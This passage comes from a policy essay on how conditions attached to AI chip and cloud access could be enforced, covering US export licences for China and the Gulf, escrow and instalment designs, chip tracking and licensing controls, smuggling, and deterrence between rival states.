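The way the government drafted its conditions is more troubling. In early 2026 the Commerce Department sent a draft to Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, who shared it with Alibaba, TikTok's owner ByteDance, and perhaps two other Chinese companies, then presented their edits to American officials. This account comes from the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026), the Republican majority's summary of his private testimony. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026) adds that it is unclear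 whether the department adopted any of the edits. Asking buyers whether they can meet a condition is reasonable, but here the seller, which wanted the deal to go ahead, gathered and presented their answers.

The Commerce Department was also slow to act in a case that began before the government had taken any share of chip revenue. American authorities began investigating in 2024 whether Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, had smuggled Nvidia chips to China, which Megaspeed denies. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he was frustrated by the department's delay in restricting exports to the company. The revenue share therefore can't explain the whole delay. Lobbying by exporters and trade talks with Beijing may well weaken enforcement more than the duty does.

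Chinese buyers have learned that a licence doesn't guarantee delivery either. On 17 November Nvidia said it was no longer shipping licensed chips to China, and gave no reason. Beijing had already restricted imports, which left about 600,000 H200s in storage in Hong Kong. If a government offers permission to buy a private company's chips as a reward, it can't promise delivery unless it can order the company to ship them.

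A government could reduce its conflict of interest by charging a fixed fee for each licence in advance. It would then keep the fees already paid if it stopped the sales, although it might still hope to sell the next licence.

### Ways to bind the funder

Several designs could make a funder's promises more credible, but each depends on someone's judgement or report.

| Remedy | Promise it mainly supports | What someone must still declare |
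|---|---|---|
| Small instalments | Both | Whether the recipient has earned the next payment |
| Money in escrow | To pay after compliance | Whether the holder should release the money |
| Automatic release or suspension | Both | That the event which triggers it has happened |
| Competition between recipients | To withhold after a breach | Which recipient has done better |
| Separate decision-maker | To withhold after a breach | Whether a breach has occurred |

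Small instalments limit what either side can lose if the other breaks the agreement, but with each payment the recipient has less left to lose by cheating. Suppose that cheating is worth 10 to the recipient, and that the funder detects half of all breaches and pays 40 in ten instalments of 4. The recipient will comply only while at least 20 remains unpaid. After the sixth instalment only 16 remains, so cheating becomes worthwhile. To keep the recipient complying, the funder can continue the payments indefinitely or hold back a large sum until the end, but a large final payment gives the funder more to gain by alleging a breach.

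Escrow, in which a third party holds the money until the recipient has earned it, can reduce that danger. In January 1981 the United States moved nearly 8 billion dollars of frozen Iranian assets into an account at the Bank of England in the name of Algeria's central bank. Once Algeria certified that the 52 American hostages had left Iran, the bank could release the money, although much of it went to repay Iran's loans. The arrangement worked between two governments that deeply distrusted each other, but the hostages' departure was easy to confirm and both governments accepted Algeria as the judge.

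The holder must also be able to resist the funder. As part of a prisoner exchange in September 2023, the United States let 6 billion dollars of Iranian oil money move from South Korea to restricted accounts in Qatar. Iran freed the prisoners. After Hamas attacked Israel the next month, American officials reportedly said they had agreed with Qatar to keep Iran from using the money for the time being. If the money goes back to the funder after a breach, the funder profits from an accusation, so it would be safer to send it to a charity that neither side controls. Chips are harder to hold this way because they lose value in storage. The H200 is already two generations behind Nvidia's newest line, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*.

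Automatic rules are meant to take away the funder's choice about whether to pay. American law cuts off most aid to a government after a military coup removes its elected leader. When Egypt's army deposed President Mohamed Morsi in July 2013, the Obama administration decided that the law did not require it to determine whether a coup had taken place. It made no determination, so the law did not force it to end $1.3 billion a year in military aid. It later chose to withhold some of the aid.

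An agreement can make such evasion harder by having the reward expire unless the funder renews it. A funder that avoids deciding whether there was a breach then stops paying, which is useful after a breach but unfair to a recipient that has complied. A formula that ties payment to a visible result, like the Amazon Fund's, avoids this problem. An AI agreement could tie payment to the number of large data centres.

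Competition between recipients helps a donor that is reluctant to withhold aid. Suppose the donor promises most of a fixed budget to whichever of two countries keeps its terms better. It can then punish one country and still spend the money on poor people in the other. It also only has to compare the two countries, not prove a breach, but if it can't see what either has done, it will reward whichever lies better. In an AI agreement, there may be too few recipients to compete, and two neighbours that lose chips might race each other to develop AI in secret.

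The remaining option is to take the decision away from whoever has a reason to keep paying. Svensson suggested that a donor could hand its aid budget to an agent that cares less about poverty and would find it easier to refuse. But *Samaritan Agents* (Hagen, 2003) shows that the donor sometimes does better with an agent that cares more about poverty than the donor does.

For chips, the separate decision-maker would need to receive none of the revenue and be free of the exporter's influence. Its judgement would still have little effect if the funder could ignore it. The Commerce Department approved 150,000 chips for Tencent after the Pentagon had listed the firm as a Chinese military company. The AI Overwatch Act, a bill before Congress, would let lawmakers block chip licences for countries such as China, much as they can block arms sales. That would make the threat to withhold chips more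 credible, but lawmakers would not have to prove a breach first, so a compliant buyer would be no surer of receiving them.

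## Can access to chips and cloud computing carry the conditions?

A government that loses a cash grant can still do whatever the agreement forbids, but a developer that loses its compute may not be able to. If the supplier in the chip case discovers a forbidden training run before it finishes, and can switch off the chips, the recipient loses the model as well as the reward. With no further penalty, the one-period rule then becomes

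p × R ≥ (1 − p) × G,

where p is the chance of discovery before the run finishes. If the model is worth 10 and the detection probability is 0.9, a reward of about 1.1 is enough, whereas a cash reward would have to be worth 11. At a detection probability of 0.5 the figures are 10 and 20, and at 0.05 they are 190 and 200. The power to stop a run therefore helps a supplier that already watches closely, and does almost nothing for one that doesn't.

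Compute is also easier to withhold than money because so few companies can supply it. According to *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), the United States and its democratic allies contribute more than 90 per cent of the value of the AI chip supply chain. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares this supply chain with nuclear trade. Many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three manufacturers, while each type of controlled nuclear equipment has 6 to 59.

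### Sold, limited or rented

How much control the supplier keeps depends on how it delivers the compute. It can sell ordinary chips, sell chips with built-in controls, or keep the chips and rent out their use.

| Form of access | What the supplier sees | How fast it can stop supply | What the customer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold chips | Its own shipments and whatever the customer reports | At the next shipment | Every chip delivered and any model trained |
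| Chips with built-in controls | Location or amount of use, if the controls work | When the chip's current permission runs out | Any model trained, and chips that may stop working |
| Supervised cloud access | The customer's identity, its chips and hours, and patterns of use | Within minutes of a decision | Models and data already copied out |

A recipient that has bought 20,000 chips can finish a forbidden run in 145 days even if the supplier stops all shipments on the first day. If it rents the same chips, the supplier can end the run at any point. But developers routinely save copies of a half-trained model, so a customer that loses access on day 100 might finish the training somewhere else.

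Cloud companies also know less about their customers than the table might suggest. They count chips and hours for billing, and can often tell training from serving users, but they don't normally read a customer's data. In August 2025 the Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud, although the company's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft learned what the unit was doing from journalists, then reviewed its own business records without opening the unit's files. Seven weeks after the report, it cut the unit off from some storage and AI services. It needed nobody's permission to do this, but the Guardian reported that the unit had already moved the data out.

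### Proposals that trade access for oversight

O'Keefe, a lawyer who formerly worked at OpenAI, proposes that the United States and its allies offer most other states an agreement. Members would regulate dangerous AI at home, share the benefits of safe systems, and keep advanced chips from non-members. They could expel a member that neglected these duties, cutting it off from frontier hardware and software.

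He doesn't expect that threat to reveal which members are neglecting their duties. Experts from a central organisation would inspect or evaluate members, members would assess each other, and the most powerful would use their intelligence services. Members that these checks found neglecting their duties would lose access, while the shared benefits would compensate states for the burden of regulation.

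O'Keefe warns that a recipient might leave the agreement and keep the chips and model weights it had received. How much a defector keeps depends heavily on which of the benefits he lists it was given. Subsidised use of a finished model leaves it with very little, while cash cannot be recovered. He also thinks the scheme probably works best if private companies do most frontier development and governments regulate them in good faith, since a government that was secretly building its own model would be regulating itself.

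Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement borrows more directly from nuclear trade, in which exporters require safeguards before they sell. An international AI agency would set standards and monitor whether states met them. Members would refuse to export large quantities of advanced chips to any state found non-compliant, but could resume sales if it began to comply. Access to chips would serve mainly as an incentive to accept verification.

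Belfield would build this system in stages. Six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) could start a registry by reporting each transfer of an individually numbered chip. Auditors would later check random samples in person. If a chip went missing, its last recorded holder would be responsible, which would give every seller a reason to vet its buyers. Members would withhold chips from outsiders only in the final stage. He treats inspections of data centres as a distant goal, and notes that the IAEA took thirteen years from its founding to agree its model terms for inspection. He also expects large chip importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to resent the scheme.

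The strictest of these proposals is MIRI's draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000, outside a monitored facility. At the speed assumed in the chip case, 16 chips would take about five years to reach the banned level, but only 18 days to reach the monitored one. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips, because methods for checking them remotely are still at an early stage.

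In a separate essay on countries that stay outside, MIRI says members could use the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial work, and poorer members would get technical help and a contribution to their costs. Non-members would get no chips or chipmaking equipment, and members might ban imports of their AI services. A state that withdrew would have 12 months to help neutralise its clusters, which addresses the problem of defectors keeping their compute. Because members get compute only if inspectors supervise it, offering compute cannot replace inspection.

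### The terms that the United States has set

American export rules are the main practical test of conditional access to compute, although they are meant to keep chips from China and other rivals rather than to limit training. The most detailed set of conditions, the AI Diffusion Rule, never applied. The Biden administration published it in January 2025, days before leaving office. It would have let about 18 close allies buy freely and kept chips from countries under American arms embargoes. Most other countries could have bought the equivalent of about 50,000 H100 chips each through 2027.

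A data-centre company could exceed its country's limit by becoming a "validated end user". It would have to meet standards for cyber and physical security, report to American officials and let them visit. A company with worldwide approval would also have to keep at least 75 per cent of its AI computing power in the United States and allied countries, and no more than 7 per cent in any other country. The funder would have done the checking, with access like an inspector's.

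Most of these requirements were due to apply from 15 May 2025, but days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce them. Industry and American partners and allies had protested against them, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, did not formally repeal the rule until November 2026. The repeal also ended the validated end-user scheme for data centres, so nobody knows whether its security conditions would have worked.

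### Chips for the Gulf

The UAE's largest AI company, G42, got its access through a separate deal. The state-backed Abu Dhabi firm used to work with Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and its president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. G42 had agreed to remove Chinese equipment, and the two companies gave the American and Emirati governments binding security assurances. Smith told Reuters that Microsoft could seek financial penalties through arbitration in London if G42 broke its commitments.

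This made Microsoft the first line of enforcement, even though it would have to accuse a company it partly owns and does business with. The agreement is not public, so outsiders can't tell how Microsoft checks compliance or whether it has ever found a breach.

The number of chips grew quickly. Microsoft said in November 2025 that its American licences for the UAE covered the equivalent of about 82,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips. The same month, the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. The American and Emirati governments had reportedly discussed 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42.

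In July 2026 the United States went further and let G42 and its cloud company, Core42, buy advanced chips without a licence. It also let eight American companies do so for their data centres in the UAE. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department cited the UAE's help against Iran, its trade with the United States and its investment there of more than a trillion dollars. These are reasons to reward an ally, and they have little to do with how G42 trains its models.

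The privilege expires on 6 April 2027 unless the two companies have become American or BIS renews it, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026). The rule doesn't explain how a company becomes American, which might mean registering in an American state or selling a majority stake. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) reports that export control experts said they had never seen such a condition and didn't know whether to take it seriously. Once BIS defined the term, anyone could check from company records whether the companies had met the condition, but a Chinese customer could still rent chips from an American-owned G42.

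### Licences for China

Since January 2026, BIS has considered applications to sell China Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. Besides the revenue share, the cap on shipments, and the rules on screening and testing, Financial Express lists a condition that sales must not reduce the production capacity available to American customers. It mentions no limit on the size of a training run.

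On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that exports of H200s had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Several large Chinese internet companies later received about 10,000 each. At the speed assumed in the chip case, 10,000 chips would take about 290 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, while Alibaba's full licensed allowance of 75,000 could do so in 39 days.

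Most of the known checks happen before the sale, and they seem to have missed obvious warning signs. One approved buyer, New Matrix, gave an address in an industrial park near Beijing. The New York Times found the building empty, and the park's management had no record of the company. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities*, which summarises the investigation, adds that the owners have ties to a private equity firm under American restrictions. This doesn't show that New Matrix misused any chips, but a supplier that doesn't know who its customer is can hardly judge whether the customer has kept its promises.

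Beijing's own restrictions also weaken the American conditions, because the United States has less to withhold when China's government already discourages companies from accepting the chips. James reports that each large company's allowance is thought to be up to 100,000 chips, and that most of the chips must stay outside mainland China.

### Renting from a third country

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could often avoid American licensing by renting chips abroad. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its export rules. BIS reversed this position in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November. A company now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that it knows will provide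 a large amount of computing power to companies from China or other countries under American arms embargoes.

The BIS rule's threshold equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). In the chip case, 750 chips would take more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations, but only 39 days to reach the ban threshold in MIRI's draft. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content to customers.

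BIS leaves much of the checking to companies. A chip supplier must find out how the data centre vets its customers and whether anyone in an embargoed country owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't answer, BIS will presume that the supplier knew of a forbidden use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). A funder could adopt a similar presumption and count a failure to answer against the customer, so that officials don't have to prove what happened inside a foreign data centre.

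The obligation continues after the sale. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre needs permission if it later starts renting its existing chips to a large Chinese customer. Data centres already doing so have 90 days to get a licence. This lets a chip supplier attach some of the conditions of rented compute to chips it has sold, though it still cannot switch the chips off.

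The threshold applies to the combined capacity of connected sites, so a data-centre company can't avoid it by splitting a customer's work between two buildings. But suppose a Chinese developer rented 700 chips from each of 15 unrelated companies through different subsidiaries. Each company would see only a small customer, not the total of 10,500 chips. BIS could find the pattern only by comparing the companies' records.

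It is too early to judge enforcement. The rule also faces legal doubts, since BIS earlier urged Congress to pass a law on remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked the power to act alone.

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of smuggling. Companies with American headquarters are exempt but must report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Officials will again depend on companies' own reports.

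### Checking where a chip is

A location check could show that a chip has left the country for which the supplier approved it. The manufacturer stores a secret key inside the chip. A trusted server later sends the chip a random number and times how long the chip takes to sign it with the key and send it back. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets the answer after 6 milliseconds, the chip can be no more than 600 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel there and back. A chip in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 45 milliseconds.

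The owner can delay the chip's answer but can't speed it up, so the chip can be made to appear farther away but not nearer. Servers in several cities can narrow down its location. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's key, because an ordinary computer in Singapore could then answer for a chip in Beijing. The owner can also ignore the server, and someone would have to visit the site to find out whether a chip that doesn't respond is broken, in storage or in another country. Even a genuine answer doesn't show what the chip is computing.

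In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional software that lets data-centre operators monitor their chips, and Reuters reported that the software could estimate the chips' location from communication delays. Washington policy debate is now over whether to make such software compulsory. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements in the proposed Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman co-sponsoring the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm his account.

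The bill might not lead to location checks anyway. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 would let the Commerce Department choose between several methods, including periodic audits at the customer's site. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that a customer with notice of an audit could move incriminating equipment beforehand. The department would have up to a year to impose the requirement. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reports that congressional leaders had agreed by early December to attach the bill to the annual defence package, but Congress still had to pass it.

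### Limiting what a chip can do

A supplier can't stop a chip it has sold just by knowing the chip's location. One design gives every chip a counter and a protected component that accepts only messages signed by the supplier. The supplier sends a licence for a fixed amount of computing, and the chip counts down as it works. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops until a new licence arrives. If the supplier discovers a breach, it can withhold the next licence rather than having to send a command to a hostile owner.

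Shorter licences give the supplier more control. In the chip case, a 90-day licence provides enough computing for about 60 per cent of a forbidden run, and a 30-day licence enough for about 20 per cent. But the counter measures only how much computing a chip does, not whether it was used to train a model or answer customers' questions, so the supplier still needs some way to discover a breach before it can decide not to renew.

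Other designs restrict the kind of work a chip can do. A chip might exchange data quickly with a few neighbouring chips but slowly with all others, which would hamper large training runs more than most services offered to customers. This control weakens as developers learn to train models over slow connections. A more ambitious design adds a secure processor that examines the chip's work and enforces rules that the parties can update. It could in principle enforce the training limit itself without showing anyone the model.

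As of 2026, these controls are research designs, and the AI chips on sale do not include them. The licensing part is familiar, since Intel has sold server processors with extra features that customers pay to unlock. It is much harder to protect the controls from a government that owns thousands of the chips and can take them apart in a laboratory. Scher and colleagues point out that owners could refuse to update the software in chips they already have. New controls would therefore not reach existing chips unless somebody found those chips first.

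Buyers may regard such controls as a threat. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chips, citing calls by American lawmakers for tracking features. Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors or kill switches, and argued that they never should. A feature that lets a supplier stop a data centre after a breach of the agreement would also let it do so during a war or a trade dispute, and a customer that fears this will want chips from another supplier.

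### Ways around the supplier

Smugglers supply chips that no licence covers. Grunewald and Fist (2025), of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. With 140,000 chips, a developer could finish a forbidden run in about three weeks. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, summarised an NBC report in *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), saying that the Justice Department had charged three people in March 2026 with illegally diverting servers worth 2.5 billion dollars to China. At a rough price of 40,000 dollars a chip, including its share of the server, those servers would hold about 60,000 chips. The authorities catch some smugglers, but we can't tell from prosecutions what share they miss.

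A customer might instead stockpile chips while it complies, and break the agreement afterwards. Belfield thinks this is difficult because each generation of chips soon becomes outdated, and a developer without new ones falls behind its competitors. That is convincing if the recipient wants to stay at the frontier, but less so if the supplier wants to prevent some fixed, dangerous capability, since better algorithms reduce the computing needed to reach it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. On that trend, a model that takes 145 days to train on the recipient's 20,000 chips today would take 48 days in a year and 16 days in two years. Chips delivered as a reward could then do more damage than when the supplier approved them, even if it had stopped all further shipments. MIRI expects non-members' stocks to shrink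 as chips wear out, but they would have to wear out very quickly to offset this.

Efficiency gains also reduce the value of the supplier's control over large data centres. After two years of the same trend, a recipient could train the model in 145 days with about 2,200 chips. To address this, MIRI proposes restricting research on better algorithms as well. That restriction requires interviews, informants and auditors, and no chip supplier could check compliance from its sales records.

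Domestic chips can make the customer independent of foreign suppliers. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier, according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). The author, a former congressman who opposes new restrictions, thinks controls encouraged this growth. He recalls voting in 1998 to treat commercial satellites as munitions, after which foreign manufacturers advertised satellites without American parts. China would probably have built its own chip industry even without the controls, and a count of chips does not show how well they perform. Still, Belfield's view in 2024 that Chinese self-sufficiency was years if not decades away looks less certain now.

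The United States could try to slow Huawei by restricting chipmaking machines as well. The Match Act, another bill in the defence package, would compel American allies to stop selling the machines to China, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). This might preserve the supplier's power for longer. But China would get nothing in return, so the restriction is closer to a sanction than to conditional funding.

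Each of these routes leaves the recipient with less to lose. They matter less for a country that has close ties to the supplier and no chip industry or large stock of chips. That description fits most possible members of Chips for Peace much better than it fits China.

### Whom would a supplier's records convince?

Cloud logs and sales registers can be excellent evidence. A cloud company can show which chips a customer used and for how long, in more detail than any satellite could. But a supplier that grants and withdraws access as a reward is not an independent verifier. A company may overlook breaches to keep a customer, and its government may allege breaches in order to hurt a rival.

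The supplier's own government has the most reason to believe the records, because it can demand the originals, question employees and prosecute a company for false statements. Even so, American officials and lawmakers don't simply trust Nvidia. Senators questioned its chief executive in early December about its compliance with export controls, and the company had already set up a board committee on the subject, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Close allies might accept the records if they could ask for the same evidence. An honest customer would also benefit from the records, which it could use to clear itself of a false accusation.

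American cloud logs would not reassure a rival such as China, which cannot search the cloud company's offices and knows that the American government can put pressure on the company. Countries that depend on American chips might say the logs convinced them even if they had doubts. Scher and colleagues expect that if the United States and China only volunteered their chips for monitoring, each would assume that the other was hiding some.

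A supplier could persuade more people by letting outsiders compare its records with those of companies that have different interests. TSMC knows how many chips it made, Nvidia how many it sold, and data centres how many they received. A cheat would have to falsify several sets of accounts in more than one country to hide 10,000 chips. Belfield's registry would make this comparison possible, but somebody would have to run the registry, investigate discrepancies and decide which company was lying. A rival would believe the result only if it trusted whoever did that work.

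## What enforces an AI agreement between rivals when no outsider verifies it?

The United States, China and the richest AI developers can pay for their own programmes, so a funder has little leverage over them. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced plans to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years. The year before, China set up a state chip fund worth about $47 billion. The reactors in the North Korean deal had a budget of $4.6 billion, and a reward of that size would hardly change OpenAI's or China's plans.

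Money can't easily replace access to the best chips, but Beijing has discouraged Chinese companies from accepting them. After November's summit in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese companies had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He thought China's own chip industry was probably many years behind.

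The gain from cheating may also be too large for any reward to offset. Suppose a government expects a secret breakthrough to bring a military advantage worth $2 trillion, and thinks its rival would detect half of all attempts. If losing the reward is the only penalty, the one-period rule requires a reward of $4 trillion, more than half of what the American federal government spends in a year. Few besides the rival could consider paying that much, and the rival's money could help finance the programme it fears.

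Rivals can instead agree to limit what they do in exchange for the same restraint from each other. They can enforce such a bargain in several ways, but all of them require some signal that a breach has happened.

| Mechanism | Signal it needs | Response | How it breaks down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal steps | Whether the other side has taken its step | Stop or reverse one's own steps | A hidden breach gives a lead that the other side can't close |
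| Right to withdraw | Evidence that justifies leaving | Resume development | The cheat is already far ahead |
| Forfeited deposits | A ruling that a breach occurred | The holder keeps the money or chips | The rivals trust nobody to hold the deposit or to rule |
| Mutual inspection | What each side's inspectors find | Complaint, then withdrawal or another penalty | Inspectors learn secrets, or the two sides dispute the findings |
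| Threatened sabotage | Intelligence that a rival is near a dangerous capability | A cyberattack or physical attack | A missed project, a false alarm or a war |

### Restraint in return for restraint

Suppose two developers agree to hold back. Each gets 3 units a quarter if both hold back, and 1 if both race and neglect safety. A developer that races while the other holds back gets 5 that quarter. Each values a unit next quarter at 0.9 of a unit now, and each will race forever once it catches the other cheating.

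Permanent restraint is worth 3 / (1 − 0.9), or 30. A developer that cheats and is caught in the same quarter gets 5 and then 1 in every later quarter, a total of 14. If it escapes detection and the advantage disappears after one quarter, it gets 5 and then returns to 3 a quarter, for a total of 32. Holding back is at least as good as cheating if

p × 14 + (1 − p) × 32 ≤ 30,

so a detection probability of about 0.11 is enough.

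Now suppose that one undetected breach produces a lasting lead, worth 4 in every later quarter even after the other developer finds out. Successful cheating is then worth 41 instead of 32, and the required detection probability rises to about 0.41. If the lead is worth 10 a quarter, those figures rise to 95 and about 0.80. Threatening to race no longer deters a developer that has already won, so almost all the deterrence has to come from early detection.

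Dividing an agreement into small steps can reduce what either side gains from a single breach. The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed in 1962 that one superpower should announce and carry out a modest concession, then wait for the other to match it before going further. If two states each agreed to destroy 100,000 AI chips in front of witnesses, in batches of 5,000, a state that stopped halfway would be only 5,000 chips ahead. A promise not to train a particular model is harder to divide, because most of the advantage may arrive with the finished model, and its owner can keep copies whatever the other side does next.

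The United States and the Soviet Union once made large reciprocal nuclear cuts without inspection. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw and destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove tactical ones from its ships. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar measures eight days later. The two sides pulled back thousands of warheads far sooner than negotiators could have agreed on inspections. But American officials later said Russia had not kept all its promises, and they had no right to inspect the storage sites to check. Both governments also had their own reasons to withdraw the weapons, since the Soviet Union was collapsing and neither wanted warheads to go missing.

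Reciprocity can fail even if both governments are honest, because companies or local officials may break the agreement. During China's campaign against air pollution in the 2010s, some local governments under-reported emissions and disabled monitors until Beijing sent its own inspection teams. A province might protect a successful AI company in the same way. False alarms are also more damaging than in a one-sided deal, because either side can end the agreement. If each side has a 5 per cent chance every quarter of wrongly accusing the other and ending the agreement, it will last only about ten quarters on average.

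### Leaving an agreement

Many arms control treaties let a party leave after giving notice, usually three or six months. A government can withdraw without persuading anyone that a breach took place, so withdrawal suits rivals that share no court. It works only if the government that leaves can still catch up. Suppose one state begins a forbidden project in January, its rival discovers it in September, and the treaty requires three months' notice. The rival can't lawfully start until December, 11 months behind. If it could leave at once, it would still be eight months behind, which may be too long.

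A party can also prepare to leave an agreement while still complying with it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 without a treaty. At the end of August 1961, Moscow announced that it would resume. Its first test followed within two days, and dozens more followed that autumn. The United States conducted a small underground test two weeks after the first Soviet test but didn't resume atmospheric testing until the following April. Other governments could easily detect the tests, but they had not seen the preparations in time. During an AI pause, a developer could similarly collect chips, data and better algorithms. Its rivals could guard against this by staying ready to resume, though that would keep much of the race going.

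### Putting money at risk

Rivals that won't accept rewards from each other might each hand a deposit to a third party, which would keep the deposit of any side caught breaching the agreement. If losing the deposit is the only penalty, deterring a breach requires p × D ≥ G, where p is the probability of detection, D is the deposit, and G is the gain from the breach. For a breach worth $50 billion and a detection probability of 0.4, each side would have to deposit at least $125 billion. Even if the two sides did all the monitoring themselves, they would still need an outsider to decide when a deposit is forfeited.

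Great powers have reason to distrust whoever holds their money. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of Russian central bank reserves, and Beijing would presumably want a deposit well beyond Washington's reach. The deposit could be chips. Harack and colleagues discuss a data centre in a neutral location that both sides have verified. Each side could keep chips there and use them as long as it complied, but would have to keep adding newer ones to maintain the deposit's value.

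Companies can make such arrangements more easily because a court or arbitrator can enforce a contract between them. But two competitors that agree to delay their products may break competition law, even if their motive is safety. They would probably need a government's approval first.

### Inspecting each other

The United States and the Soviet Union verified their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles without an outside agency, by sending their own inspectors to each other's bases and factories. The inspections gave each side evidence it could trust, but the two sides had nobody to settle later disagreements. The right to inspect expired in 2001. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied this and accused the United States of violations too. In January 2019 Russia displayed the missile in Moscow, but American officials stayed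 away, arguing that looking at it would not show how far it could fly. The treaty ended that August.

In 1991, Argentina and Brazil set up a joint agency through which each country's inspectors check the other's nuclear plants. They also agreed that year to let in the IAEA. Mutual inspection could reassure the neighbours about each other, but other governments might have suspected them of covering for one another.

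Harack and colleagues think a state can learn little about another's computing without its cooperation, which would make mutual inspection particularly useful for AI. It would also be particularly intrusive, since an OpenAI engineer sent to count Anthropic's training runs could hardly avoid learning something about how Anthropic trains its models. Chinese officials inspecting an American data centre would pose a similar problem, especially if it also served the Pentagon. Rivals could more easily admit an outsider that wasn't developing its own model.

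### The threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a form of deterrence that doesn't require an agreement. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that if one state came close to dominating the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. The rivals might begin by spying and covertly degrading training runs. If that failed, they could attack data centres and power stations with malicious software, and eventually with missiles. A state that expected this would have little reason to try. The paper calls this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

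Sabotage addresses the weakness of reciprocity because it can remove the cheat's lead. In the example of the two developers, one that has cheated undetected expects a payoff of 41, but this falls back towards 14 if its rival later finds out and destroys the advantage. The prospect of sabotage could therefore deter cheating even when discovery comes too late for retaliation, as long as the attack succeeds. But the damage can be temporary. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, is thought to have destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran soon replaced them. A developer that kept copies of a model in several places might recover even faster.

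The critics focus on whether rivals could tell when to act. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that rivals could not reliably observe each other's progress. They might miss a breakthrough in algorithms, or attack a harmless project that looked threatening. David Abecassis of MIRI questioned the proposed trigger, in which AI systems begin to improve themselves rapidly, because a rival might recognise this too late to act. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence has never required perfect information.

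That reply is reasonable for a threat that nobody wants to test, but less reassuring when a government has to decide whether to bomb a data centre in a nuclear-armed country. A determined rival may ignore a threat that seems too frightening to carry out, and a false alarm could start a war if governments carry out the threat readily. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang themselves suggest more transparency, including inspections by AI systems that would protect the secrets they saw. Reliable verification would make sabotage less necessary and less likely to hit the wrong target.

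### What the developers have promised

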